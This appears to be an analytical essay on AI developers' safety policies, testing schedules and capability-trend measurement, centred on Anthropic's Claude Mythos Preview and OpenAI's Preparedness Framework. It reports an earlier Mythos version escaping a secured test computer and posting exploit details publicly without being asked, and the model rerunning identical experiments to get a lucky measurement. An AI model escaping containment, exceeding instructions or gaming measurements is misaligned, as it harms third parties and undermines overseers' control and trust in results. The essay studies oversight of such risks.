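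If effective compute grows by a factor of *G* each year, it takes 12 × ln *F* / ln *G* months to grow by a factor of *F*. Two of the growth rates in the table come from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Version 3.4 (2026) gives an illustrative example in which computing power rises threefold a year and algorithms improve threefold, which together make ninefold growth. In version 2.0, Anthropic estimated that growth had averaged about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. The other two rows assume that the rate of progress doubles, so that one year brings two years' worth of growth. This squares the yearly factor, which turns 9 into 81 and 35 into 1,225.

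| Yearly growth in effective compute | Time for a fourfold rise | Time for a sixfold rise | Growth in three months | Growth in six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9-fold | 7.6 months | 9.8 months | 1.7-fold | 3-fold |
| 35-fold | 4.7 months | 6.0 months | 2.4-fold | 5.9-fold |
| 81-fold | 3.8 months | 4.9 months | 3-fold | 9-fold |
| 1,225-fold | 2.3 months | 3.0 months | 5.9-fold | 35-fold |

If effective compute grew ninefold a year, a model's would triple in the six months between tests, well within the old sixfold buffer. At the 35-fold annual rate that Anthropic estimated for 2018 to 2024, it would rise 5.9-fold in six months, almost the size of that buffer, and 2.4-fold in three months.

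The fourfold trigger might not have prevented this. Anthropic's estimate of 35-fold growth a year combines 4.2-fold growth in computing power, 2.8-fold in algorithmic efficiency and 3-fold in improvements made after the initial training, the last an informal estimate. The company planned to track effective compute during the initial training, which leaves out the third factor. The other two together give growth of about 12-fold a year, so a fourfold rise would take almost seven months. The six-month limit would come first, and total growth by then would be 5.9-fold.

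Version 2.0 also removed the buffer's fixed size, so Anthropic made no claim that the new interval fitted inside the old buffer. Anthropic wrote that the science of evaluations was not mature enough to say precisely how large the gap between a model and a threshold should be. That is a fair reason not to rely on the number six, but Version 2.0 doubled the calendar interval, when uncertainty about the right buffer is normally a reason to leave a larger margin or test more often.

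Effective compute is also only a proxy for ability, and a given increase in it doesn't correspond to a fixed increase in dangerous skills. METR's time horizons measure ability more directly, at least for work that is mostly software tasks. In November 2026 METR reported that these time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace they grow 1.8-fold in three months and 3.2-fold in six. If the newest model could complete eight-hour tasks half the time when tested, the newest model six months later could complete tasks of about 25 hours half the time.

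Models now change as much in three months as they did in six when the doubling time was seven months. The three-month testing interval that Anthropic gave up in 2024 would therefore suit the pace of 2026 better than the six-month interval that replaced it.

### From a number to an argument

Version 2.0 replaced the sixfold buffer with a requirement that Anthropic argue that a model was far enough from each capability threshold. The company had to consider the most likely ways an attacker might use the model, test it without the safety training that might hide its abilities, and allow for the tools and expert help that a realistic attacker would have. It also had to forecast informally how much the results might improve with further training and better elicitation before the next full round of tests.

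The policy required Anthropic to show that the model was unlikely to reach a threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". Anthropic did not have to show that a model would remain safe if somebody discovered a much better way of using it. This standard of proof assumes gradual progress, but it is practical because no company could rule out every surprise. The policy also allowed for some ordinary progress by considering that thieves or customers might later improve the model.

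Unlike a fixed number, an argument can adapt to changing circumstances. If progress sped up, the forecast should show less room before a threshold, and Anthropic might act earlier. If a model was only just below a threshold, the official responsible for the policy could also limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase until ASL-3 protections were ready. But outsiders can, at least in principle, check a sixfold buffer more easily than a judgement that a model is "sufficiently far" from danger.

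In 2023, Anthropic proposed tracking effective compute through general measures, such as a model's loss in predicting text. In 2024, it planned to use data related to its capability thresholds instead, such as data on coding and science. This was an improvement because it makes the company less likely to miss a sudden rise in one dangerous skill, which is the weakness in Google's checks between full tests. Anthropic could still miss skills that its tests don't cover.

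Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) kept both the fourfold trigger and the six-month limit, so the schedule stayed the same until February 2026.

### Scheduled reports

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced the fixed testing schedule with a schedule for publishing Risk Reports. In these reports, Anthropic describes what its models can do, how they might cause a catastrophe, what protections it has, and why it thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk.

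| Version | What triggers full tests or a report | Safety buffer |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | Tests after every fourfold rise in effective compute and every three months | Sixfold rise in effective compute |
| 2.0 to 2.2 (October 2024 to February 2026) | Tests after a fourfold rise or six months of accumulated improvements | No figure; an argument that the model is far enough from each threshold |
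| 3.0 (February 2026) | A report every three to six months, plus a discussion of any released model "significantly more capable" than those in the last report | No figure |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | A report every three to six months, plus an analysis of any released model "significantly more capable" than all those whose risks Anthropic has publicly analysed | No figure |

The three to six months in the 2026 versions are not directly comparable with the earlier intervals, because Anthropic now promises to publish on a schedule rather than to test on one. The company may well test more often than it publishes a Risk Report, since it also releases a "system card" describing the abilities and safety of new models. But the policy no longer limits how much effective compute can grow between full tests.

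The extra analyses handle sudden jumps in capability better than a fixed reporting schedule does. If a new model is far more capable than its predecessors, Anthropic has to discuss the added risk when it releases the model, however recently it published a report. The rule also works for gradual progress, because Anthropic compares a new model with those whose risks it has already analysed, not just with the one before it. Several improvements that were each too small to require analysis would eventually add up to a significant one.

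However, Anthropic decides what counts as significant, and the policy gives no figure. Version 2.0 defined "notably more capable" as a fourfold rise, which an employee or auditor could cite to argue that the company had missed a test. Under the 2026 wording, they would have to dispute Anthropic's judgement.

A separate rule covers models that Anthropic uses only internally. If the company decides that such a model could pose significantly greater risks than the models it has already analysed, either from automated research or from pursuing goals its developers did not intend, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. The 30 days start with that decision, even if staff are already using the model. If the company takes two months after staff start using a model to recognise the risk, outsiders may wait three months to hear about it.

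Version 3.4 also lets each report describe Anthropic's models as they were up to 30 days before publication. If the next report comes six months later, readers may be relying on seven-month-old information by the time it appears. With time horizons doubling every 3.6 months, the length of task that models can complete would have grown almost fourfold in that time. Anthropic should publish an extra analysis in the meantime if it has released a significantly more capable model, but that again depends on its own judgement.

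None of this shows that the expectation of gradual progress led to the new schedule. Anthropic says the 30-day allowance exists because very recent changes are hard to include at short notice, which is a matter of workload. It attributes the wider rewrite to competition, arguing that the world might be less safe if one developer paused while others continued. That argument explains why Anthropic made fewer unconditional promises about safeguards, but not why it chose three to six months for its reports. Law is not an obvious cause either, because GovAI notes that laws in California, New York and the European Union built on company frameworks of this kind, and Anthropic says it handles legal requirements that go beyond the policy in separate documents.

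The company's confidence in smooth progress also seems to have become more guarded. In 2024, Anthropic cited smooth improvement as a reason not to worry about a missing measurement. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, still bases its safety case partly on experience with earlier models, which it says makes severe hidden misalignment (a tendency to pursue goals the developers did not intend) unlikely in newer ones. Like OpenAI's case for learning from releases, this argument depends on some continuity in behaviour between generations. But the report also lists as a limitation that the relevant abilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale".

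### The threshold for automated research

A fixed reporting interval becomes riskier if AI starts to speed up its own development. Anthropic has had a capability threshold for this since version 2.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, and has rewritten the threshold several times.

In October 2024, a model would reach the threshold if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, or if it caused a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress. Anthropic defined this acceleration as two years of average progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, in a single year. At 35-fold annual growth, that meant a rise of roughly 1,000-fold. In March 2025 Anthropic split the two conditions into separate thresholds, with stricter security for the second.

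Version 3.0 dropped the entry-level researcher threshold but kept the one for compressing two years of progress into one. Readers then pointed out that "doubling the rate of progress" could mean doubling researchers' productivity. Anthropic clarified in April that it meant the growth of AI capabilities as a whole. The two can differ greatly, because research also depends on computing power and doubling the effort does not necessarily double the progress.

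Under version 3.4, a model reaches the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times their cost. The threshold is also reached if the rate of progress doubles, plausibly in large part because of automated research, and the doubling seems likely to lead to still faster progress. Anthropic compares the rate both with what it would otherwise expect and with the fastest progress it saw sustained over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much to the work.

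This threshold concerns acceleration rather than a jump, so a company could cross it while progress stayed continuous in inputs. But more progress would then happen between reports. In Anthropic's illustration, if the rate doubled just after a report came out, six months would bring a ninefold rise, as much as the company had previously expected in a year and more than its entire original buffer.

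Noticing that the rate has doubled also takes time. After one month, effective compute would have grown about 1.2-fold at the normal rate and 1.4-fold at the doubled rate, a difference that ordinary measurement errors could hide. Anthropic partly deals with this by counting a doubling it expects as well as one it has observed, although an expectation is harder to verify.

In METR's data, the doubling time for time horizons fell from seven months to 3.6, which is close to a doubling of the rate of progress on that measure. This does not establish that Anthropic has crossed the threshold, because time horizons cover mainly software tasks, and larger budgets and more staff can also speed up progress. Someone has to judge how much of the change comes from automated research.

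In July 2026 Anthropic added that the threshold would not count as crossed if AI tools made progress much faster than it would have been without them, but the overall pace stayed constant or slowed. The company argued that there could then be good reason to expect the existing trend to continue. That reasoning is sound as long as whatever is slowing progress persists. If a shortage of chips were hiding the effect of automated research, the pace could rise sharply when new chips arrived, even though the AI systems doing the research had not changed, and the company would have had less time to prepare. Anthropic acknowledges that the threshold, which it intends to capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, "has proven difficult to operationalize".

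### Ruling the threshold out

For a while Anthropic could avoid these difficulties with a simpler test. Under versions 2.0 to 2.2, it only had to show that a model could not independently complete a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. This worked because models should be able to do such tasks before they can replace a researcher. Once models can do them, the test is no longer useful, and the company has to judge how close the models are to the actual threshold.

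On February 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the entry-level researcher threshold, which was still in force. But it wrote that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". Crossing the threshold would have obliged the company to identify the most pressing risks from misaligned models and explain how it had reduced them. Anthropic had already promised to write sabotage risk reports for all future frontier models clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, and it published one for Opus 4.6 the same day. Because the test was uncertain, it was sensible to do some of the work that a positive result would have required without waiting for one.

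Gradual progress helps a company predict roughly when its models will approach a threshold, but makes it harder to agree that a model has reached it. If models went from helping with research to replacing researchers in one step, staff would probably notice. When each model takes over slightly more of the work than the last, no particular release clearly crosses the threshold, and people can reasonably disagree about where it lies.

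Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced the disputed threshold with a much higher one, the ability to compress two years of progress into one. Anthropic therefore no longer had to decide whether its models could do an entry-level researcher's job. The new policy still covers the lower level of risk through a separate threshold for AI systems that are trusted with sensitive work and might be able to sabotage it. Anthropic must assess the risk from these systems in its reports.

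The more subjective a judgement becomes, the more it matters who checks it. METR reviewed the automated-research section of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. Anthropic asks outside reviewers to comment publicly on whether a report contains enough information, whether its reasoning is sound, and where they disagree with its main claims. Neither the reviewing organisation nor the people who carry out the review may have a financial interest in the company.

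However, Anthropic must obtain a full review of this kind only if it both concludes that a model has crossed the automated-research threshold and removes important information from the public report. This is a weakness because the conclusion that most needs checking, that a model has not crossed the threshold, does not trigger a compulsory review. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps oversee the company, has been able to request a review in other cases, which partly addresses the weakness.

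EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic said, in a roadmap dated October 19, that rules against deploying dangerous models might need to be combined with measures on the pace of development. Such measures would need a reliable way to tell when progress has departed from its earlier trend. Anthropic had already tried to determine whether this had happened with Claude Mythos Preview.

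## Claude Mythos Preview and the test for a break in the trend

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, two months after releasing Claude Opus 4.6, its previous best model. The new model did so much better on many tests that Anthropic called the gain a "striking leap" and decided not to offer the model to the public. If Anthropic's models had started to improve faster, the company had planned its safety tests for the wrong pace. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and safety, explains how the company checked whether the pace had changed.

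### From many benchmarks to one score

No single benchmark can track several years of progress, because early models fail almost all of a hard test and later ones pass almost all of an easy one. Epoch AI therefore combines many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Anthropic made its own version, the Anthropic ECI (AECI), by adding benchmarks it uses internally.

Both indexes rely on item response theory, a statistical method that can also compare students who took different exams. It places the ability of each model and the difficulty of each test on one scale. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses a common form of the theory for mathematics questions, in which the chance that model *i* answers question *j* correctly is

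σ(*a*<sub>*j*</sub>(*θ*<sub>*i*</sub> − *b*<sub>*j*</sub>))

Here *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the question separates stronger models from weaker ones. The function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*x*</sup>) turns any number into a probability. When ability equals difficulty, the model succeeds half the time. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best reproduce the known results, so no model has to take every test.

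The table shows what the formula predicts for two models six points apart. The value of *a*, 0.2, is invented for illustration.

| Difficulty of the test | Model with ability 153 | Model with ability 159 |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | 99.0% | 99.7% |
| 150 | 65% | 86% |
| 160 | 20% | 45% |

The easiest test barely distinguishes the two models. Anthropic had this problem with Mythos Preview, whose score was unusually uncertain because most of Anthropic's benchmarks were too easy for it.

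Anthropic fitted the index to about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. Only a few models and benchmarks connected the two sets of results, so AECI scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's public scores.

### How far the line bent

Anthropic then plotted its own models' scores against time, using each model's best setting and leaving out any model that did not beat all the earlier ones. It chose one model as a breakpoint, fitted a straight line to the scores before it and another to the scores after it, and divided the later slope by the earlier one. A ratio of 1 would mean the pace had not changed. Anthropic repeated the calculation with each of the three models before Mythos Preview as the breakpoint.

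The slope after the break was between 1.86 and 4.3 times the slope before it, depending on where the break was placed. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, the slope rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year. With the break at Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, which means the two months between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview brought more than eight months of progress at the earlier rate. But the later line then depends on just two models, so an error in either score could change the slope a great deal. Placing the break at Opus 4.5 adds a third model to that line and cuts the ratio by more than half.

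Measuring how far Mythos Preview stood above the old trend gives a slightly smaller figure. Anthropic later fitted a line through the eight frontier models up to Opus 4.6. The line rose by about 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above it. That put the model about five months ahead of the trend, so Anthropic had made roughly seven months of progress in two months.

To test these results, Anthropic recalculated the scores 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks, and tried removing whole families of benchmarks and groups of models. It also repeated the analysis for each earlier release, using only the data available then, to see whether every new model had looked like a break when it came out. Its main concern was the choice of benchmarks, since a different reasonable selection could make Mythos Preview look stronger or weaker.

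The system card describes the slope ratio as relatively stable when benchmarks and models are removed, but concludes that the size of the bend "varies significantly" with the data and method. The direction of the change is much more certain than its size. In a later version of the index, Mythos Preview scored 158.9, with a 95% interval from 156.2 to 162.8. A model on the old trend would have scored about 153, below that range.

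### METR reaches the limit of its tasks

METR's time horizons are an outside check. METR fits a curve to a model's success rate on progressively longer tasks, and the time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. METR estimated that Mythos Preview's time horizon was at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours.

When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* on May 8, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The Decoder reports that METR thought it could still use the tasks to identify a much more capable model, but not to make precise comparisons or extrapolate.

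Opus 4.6's time horizon was about 12 hours. If time horizons double every four months, a model released two months later should manage about 17 hours, so METR's result could be an ordinary point on the trend. The interval also includes both a decline from Opus 4.6 and a more than fourfold gain.

The measurements were already imprecise before Mythos Preview. METR had put Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. One of its researchers wrote in a note (METR, 2026) that the true figure could be 3.5 or 6.5 hours. Comparisons between models are a little more precise, according to the same note, because models' results on the tasks are correlated.

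METR and Anthropic also measured different versions of Mythos Preview. *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI*, a post on the blog abstatisticalconsulting, notes that METR tested an early version from February or March, while the AECI score belongs to the version launched in April. The UK's AI Security Institute found a substantial gap between the two versions on some hacking tests. The blog had predicted a time horizon of 40.3 hours for the launch version, based on the past relationship between AECI scores and time horizons. That would have meant time horizons doubling about every five weeks since Opus 4.6, but METR's tasks could not have confirmed it.

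### Opus 4.7 returns to the old trend

Nine days after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) reports that the company acknowledged Opus 4.7 was weaker than the unreleased Mythos Preview. Opus 4.7 was about one point above the old trend of 13.6 points a year, a difference within the margin of error.

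Claude Opus 4.8 followed on May 28. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model compares it with Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 on the same 11 evaluations. Mythos Preview scored 158.3, Opus 4.7 scored 154.1 and Opus 4.8 scored 155.5. Opus 4.8 came six weeks after Opus 4.7 and gained 1.4 points, compared with about 1.6 expected at the old pace.

Whatever improved Mythos Preview therefore did not improve the Opus models in the same way. This is strong evidence that a general speed-up had not already reached all of Anthropic's work. But Anthropic may have started training Opus 4.7 before Mythos Preview could contribute much to it, so Opus 4.7's score is weak evidence about how Mythos Preview would affect later research.

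### Possible causes

Mythos Preview may have been above the trend because it is a larger model. Mowshowitz takes this view in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, where he reads Opus 4.7's return to the trend line as a sign of it. He adds that Anthropic probably tested Mythos Preview after a longer delay than other models, which could also make it look more advanced for its release date. Later models fit the size explanation too. As late as July 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reported that Opus 5 was not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, a public model built after Mythos Preview.

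If the model's size was the main cause of the bend, gradualists have little to explain, because Anthropic's trend test tracks progress by date and cannot distinguish a jump in ability from a jump in computing power. However, the system card gives neither the model's size nor the computation used to train it, and Anthropic attributes the bend to specific advances by human researchers. Those advances could have made a larger model possible or improved a model of ordinary size.

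Anthropic may also have been catching up with its rivals. Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.7* page gives Opus 4.6 a public ECI score of 156, compared with 160 for a model that OpenAI released in March 2026. Four points is about three months of progress at the industry's recent pace, so part of Mythos Preview's gain could be a jump for Anthropic but not for the field. Catching up explains Mythos Preview's hacking ability less well, because Epoch AI found that it was much better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at developing exploits, programs that take advantage of security flaws. Catching up also doesn't explain how Anthropic made the gain.

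Better training for agents is another possibility, and it has a precedent. Using the public ECI, Epoch AI found that the pace of frontier progress had already nearly doubled, from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. Its method was similar to Anthropic's, but it used 17 record-setting models from many developers and estimated the breakpoint from the data, with the best fit at April 8, 2024. The 90% interval for the speed-up was 1.3 to 3.1 times, and the interval for its date was March 2023 to August 2024.

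Epoch AI linked this acceleration to reasoning models and to greater use of reinforcement learning, in which models learn from whether their attempts succeed. The timing fits only loosely, since OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024. A later Epoch AI analysis, which tested how well eight kinds of curve predicted new results, supports the link more strongly. It found evidence of acceleration in the ECI, METR's time horizons and a mathematics index. The best fit used separate lines for reasoning models and other models, with a one-off jump between them and a slope two to three times as steep for the reasoning models. Several smoothly accelerating curves fit almost as well, so the data cannot establish whether the change was a sudden break.

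Epoch's fourth measure, an index based on the WeirdML benchmark, showed no acceleration. Models taking WeirdML get five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools, and recent training has not focused on this setting. The three measures that did accelerate consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers automatically. Better training on checkable tasks could explain why Mythos Preview improved so much on them while experts found it much weaker at devising new biological research. But if a new training method was the main cause, it is unclear why Opus 4.7 did not benefit equally.

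Anthropic's "old trend" started with Claude 3 Opus, released in March 2024, close to Epoch's estimated break. Opus 4.7 had therefore returned to a pace that was already fast by the standards of 2023.

The most worrying explanation is that AI had started to speed up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic interviewed the people behind the advances it could identify, and they said the models of the time had not helped significantly. This is the most direct evidence against the explanation, but outsiders cannot check it because Anthropic considers the details commercially sensitive. The company says it gave external reviewers some additional detail. It also points out that any speed-up before April would have come from earlier models, since Mythos Preview could not have helped build itself from the start.

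### The scale has no natural units

A ratio of slopes means little unless a point represents the same amount of ability everywhere on the scale. Suppose three models, released at equal intervals, have time horizons of 8, 16 and 32 hours. The second gain is twice as large as the first in hours, so progress seems to be accelerating, but each gain is one doubling. Whether the same results show a break therefore depends on the scale.

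Epoch takes the logarithm of METR's time horizons before looking for a break, which amounts to counting doublings. This is sensible because it makes the past trend roughly straight, but it doesn't prove that each doubling is an equal step in intelligence, usefulness or danger. METR also notes that time horizons differ between subjects by orders of magnitude, so an hour is not a fixed amount of difficulty.

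The AECI's points are more plausibly equal in size than those of an arbitrary score. If the formula is right, each extra point multiplies a model's odds of success on a given test by the same factor, which is about 1.22 when *a* is 0.2. But this makes the points equal only as measures of benchmark success. A six-point gain could improve a model's office work slightly and its hacking a great deal, depending on which tasks it had narrowly been unable to do.

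In Anthropic's own hacking tests, how large an advance Mythos Preview appeared to be depended heavily on the measure used. On CyberGym, which asks models to reproduce known flaws in real software, Mythos Preview scored 83% and Opus 4.6 scored 67%, a solid but unremarkable improvement. In earlier work on flaws in the Firefox browser, Opus 4.6 had produced a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic turned those flaws into a formal test, without some of the browser's normal defences, Mythos Preview built exploits very reliably. An engineer could have seen gradual progress or a sudden jump, depending on which of these results they looked at.

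Epoch AI later built an index for hacking alone, the Cyber-ECI, and found an unambiguous big jump in models' ability to exploit flaws in code. The size of Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 had been hard to see at first because both models scored close to the maximum on many of the available tests, but new, harder tests made it visible.

Expressing a gain in months avoids part of the problem. If ordinary Opus models needed until September 2026 to match Mythos Preview, then the model was five months early, no matter how the capability scale is stretched. But the five-month estimate comes from extending a straight line into the future, and a trend that is straight on one scale may be curved on another. A safety team also can't use the estimate to determine whether the model has reached a dangerous level, which is why Anthropic relied on what Mythos Preview could do to real software when deciding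 about its release.

### Who could use the model

Anthropic began tightening its safeguards before it had a final model to measure. Early signs during training suggested that Mythos Preview would be very capable, and the company worried that the model might damage internal systems. For the first time, Anthropic held a 24-hour alignment review before letting staff use an early version widely, which they could do from February 24.

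This is how a company that normally expects gradual progress should respond to a model far above expectations, but a day is a short time to look for rare failures. In one later test, a simulated user told an earlier version of the model, which Anthropic had already deployed internally, to escape from a secured computer and send a message to a researcher. The model succeeded by gaining broad access to the internet. It then posted details of its exploit on several public websites without being asked.

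Further tests showed that Mythos Preview could, with little human help, find previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and write programs to exploit them. Outside testers found that it was the first frontier model to complete an attack on a simulated corporate network, a task they estimated would take an expert more than ten hours.

Anthropic gave access to a limited number of organisations that maintain important software, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Ars Technica's *AI on the couch* (2026) names Microsoft and Apple among them. The partners could use the model only for cybersecurity. Finding a flaw is the first step in both repairing and attacking software, so the company hoped to give defenders a head start. It monitored the partners for misuse but did not automatically block suspicious requests, because legitimate security work often resembles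 an attack.

This restriction was the most important practical limit on the model, but Anthropic states that its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require it. The policy did require the extra risk analysis that a significantly more capable model triggers. Anthropic also issued a separate *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on the danger of the model pursuing goals of its own. Anthropic restricted the model because of its hacking ability, and would have had the same reason to restrict a model that reached that level gradually.

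Anthropic prepared for a wider release of models in Mythos Preview's class by first testing safeguards on Opus 4.7, a weaker model. The safeguards automatically block high-risk hacking requests, and Anthropic said that experience with them would help it eventually release the stronger models. OpenAI makes a similar argument for iterative deployment. In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public with safeguards of this kind and gave trusted partners a less restricted configuration of the same model, called Claude Mythos 5. When Fable 5's safeguards detect a request about hacking, the weaker Opus 4.8 answers instead.

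### Why Anthropic judged that the research threshold was not crossed

A bend in the capability trend matters for Anthropic's threshold on automated research, which a model can cross by roughly doubling the pace of AI progress. Estimates of Mythos Preview's slope ratio ranged from almost 2 to more than 4. Anthropic still concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold, because the policy concerns acceleration caused by AI. It was less confident in this conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

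Anthropic's staff reported a roughly fourfold gain in productivity. Anthropic estimated that this was not enough to double overall progress, because research also depends on computing power. It thought that doubling progress would take a productivity gain roughly ten times as large, or about 40-fold. If progress rises as a fixed power of researchers' output, the exponent is about 0.19, and a fourfold gain in productivity makes progress about 1.3 times as fast.

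The conclusion depends heavily on that exponent. If it were 0.4, a fourfold gain would make progress 1.7 times as fast, and progress would double before staff became six times as productive. The threshold would then be much closer than Anthropic's calculation suggests.

Anthropic gave more weight to its staff's daily experience. Staff had used Mythos Preview extensively, and it did not seem close to replacing the company's researchers and engineers, especially senior ones. In one case, the model finished a performance task, then ran about 160 more experiments, most of them on identical code, to try to get a lucky measurement. Staff also followed up on early reports that it had made major research contributions by itself. The contributions were real but smaller than people had first thought, and in some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach a human had specified.

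Other evidence was less reassuring. Mythos Preview passed the top human thresholds on all but one of the research tasks that Anthropic had previously used to rule out dangerous ability, so Anthropic no longer relied on them for its decision. In a trial by outside testers, Mythos Preview rediscovered four of the five key insights behind an unpublished machine-learning project, while Opus 4.6 found two. The testers estimated that an experienced engineer would need several days to a week to develop and test the ideas Mythos Preview found.

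Anthropic also polled 18 of its staff. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it an even chance of doing so after three months of improvements to the software around it. For the previous model, the numbers had fallen after a discussion to clarify the question. The company suspected they would fall again, but it did not hold a discussion this time. The official responsible for the policy made the final judgement, based on conversations with staff and observation of their work. Anthropic admits that it is hard to show outsiders the basis for this judgement.

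### A jump or a steeper trend

In April, Anthropic wrote that its capability trajectory had "bent upward" but that it did not know whether future models would continue the steeper trend.

Mythos 5 provided a test two months later. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 gives Mythos 5 an AECI of 161.3, compared with 158.9 for Mythos Preview. The gain of 2.4 points in 63 days is almost exactly what the earlier trend of 13.6 points a year predicts. Anthropic concluded that progress was continuing along that trend, "simply shifted up by the Mythos Preview capability jump", and saw no sign that gains were compounding from one model to the next.

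METR's brief assessment gave a similar result. It ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and judged the results consistent with progress roughly in line with the trend, though it could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities.

The evidence is stronger against the steepest version of the trend than against a moderate acceleration. If scores had risen at 67.4 points a year, Mythos 5 should have scored about 170, above its 95% interval of 157.3 to 165.4. If the old pace had doubled, it should have scored about 163.6, which is inside the interval. Two months of data and one new model cannot exclude a doubling, which is the change Anthropic's research threshold describes.

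A company would need to respond differently in each case. The table shows how many AECI points a safety buffer would have to cover between full tests, leaving out errors in the tests. The last row assumes one more jump as large as Mythos Preview's (5.8 points above trend) between tests.

| What happens between tests | Tests every six months | Tests every three months |
|---|---|---|
| The old trend continues | 6.8 points | 3.4 points |
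| The pace doubles | 13.6 points | 6.8 points |
| The old trend continues, with one jump | 12.6 points | 9.2 points |

With tests every six months, a doubled pace of progress and a single jump require buffers of about the same size. Testing twice as often halves the buffer needed for the doubled pace but reduces the one needed for the jump by only about a quarter, because the whole jump can still happen between two tests.

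## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and the 2026 rise in hacking ability

Four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI found that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might have reached the most dangerous level of hacking ability in its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI first published the framework in December 2023. Like Anthropic and Google, OpenAI began with a testing rule based on growth in effective compute and later dropped it.

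### How a test result becomes a decision

OpenAI judged Astra under the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which covers abilities that could cause "severe harm", defined as the death or serious injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. OpenAI tracks three categories of ability most closely, each with two thresholds. A model reaches High if it significantly worsens an existing risk, and Critical if it creates a new kind of threat with no ready precedent.

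| Tracked category | A model is High if it | A model is Critical if it |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat | lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or does all the technical work of making a biological threat without human help |
| Cybersecurity | automates whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of significant flaws | finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack on such targets from a high-level goal |
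| AI self-improvement | helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would | does research at a superhuman level, or makes each new generation of models take a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

A model rated High in any category needs strong security against theft. Before releasing a model rated High in biology or hacking, OpenAI must also have protections against misuse, such as refusals, monitoring or restricted access. If the model is rated High in hacking, OpenAI also wants protections in place before large-scale internal use to prevent the model from acting on its own. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. It must then apply those safeguards during development, even if it never plans to release the model.

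OpenAI starts with automated tests and chooses in advance, for each one, a score that would suggest a model has reached a threshold. Testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses, and they treat the result as a minimum because somebody may later find a better way to use the model. A group of senior staff, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the scores and can ask for slower "deep dives", such as laboratory studies or tests by outsiders. If the group decides that a model has crossed a threshold, it also reviews a report on the safeguards and recommends what to do.

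The chief executive, or someone they appoint, makes the final decision and can act without the group. The board can reverse that decision. OpenAI can therefore still release a model that crosses the High threshold if its leaders judge that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

One threshold makes sense only if dangerous change happens slowly. OpenAI's example of Critical self-improvement is a new generation of models every four weeks, sustained for several months. After three months at that pace, OpenAI would already have built about three new generations. OpenAI calls this measure a lagging indicator and pairs it with a leading one, the superhuman researcher. The leading indicator depends much more on judgement.

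### From every doubling to every release

In its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), OpenAI said it would test its models as often as needed to catch any significant change in ability, including whenever effective compute more than doubled or after a major algorithmic breakthrough. The doubling interval was much stricter than Anthropic's fourfold interval or Google's sixfold one. If effective compute grows 12-fold a year, it doubles in a little over three months, half the time it takes to quadruple.

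Testing at every doubling depends less on gradual progress than testing at longer intervals does, because less can change between tests. The breakthrough rule also allowed for sudden gains. OpenAI warned that a model able to do AI research by itself could cause progress too fast for people to anticipate.

However, the 2023 draft relied heavily on forecasts. OpenAI planned monthly reports on how risks were likely to develop, because some protections take a long time to build. In one example, staff discover a much better way of prompting models and realise that a model still in training will reach Critical hacking ability within six months. OpenAI then stops developing that model until protections are ready. Even in this example of a sudden discovery, the company has six months to respond.

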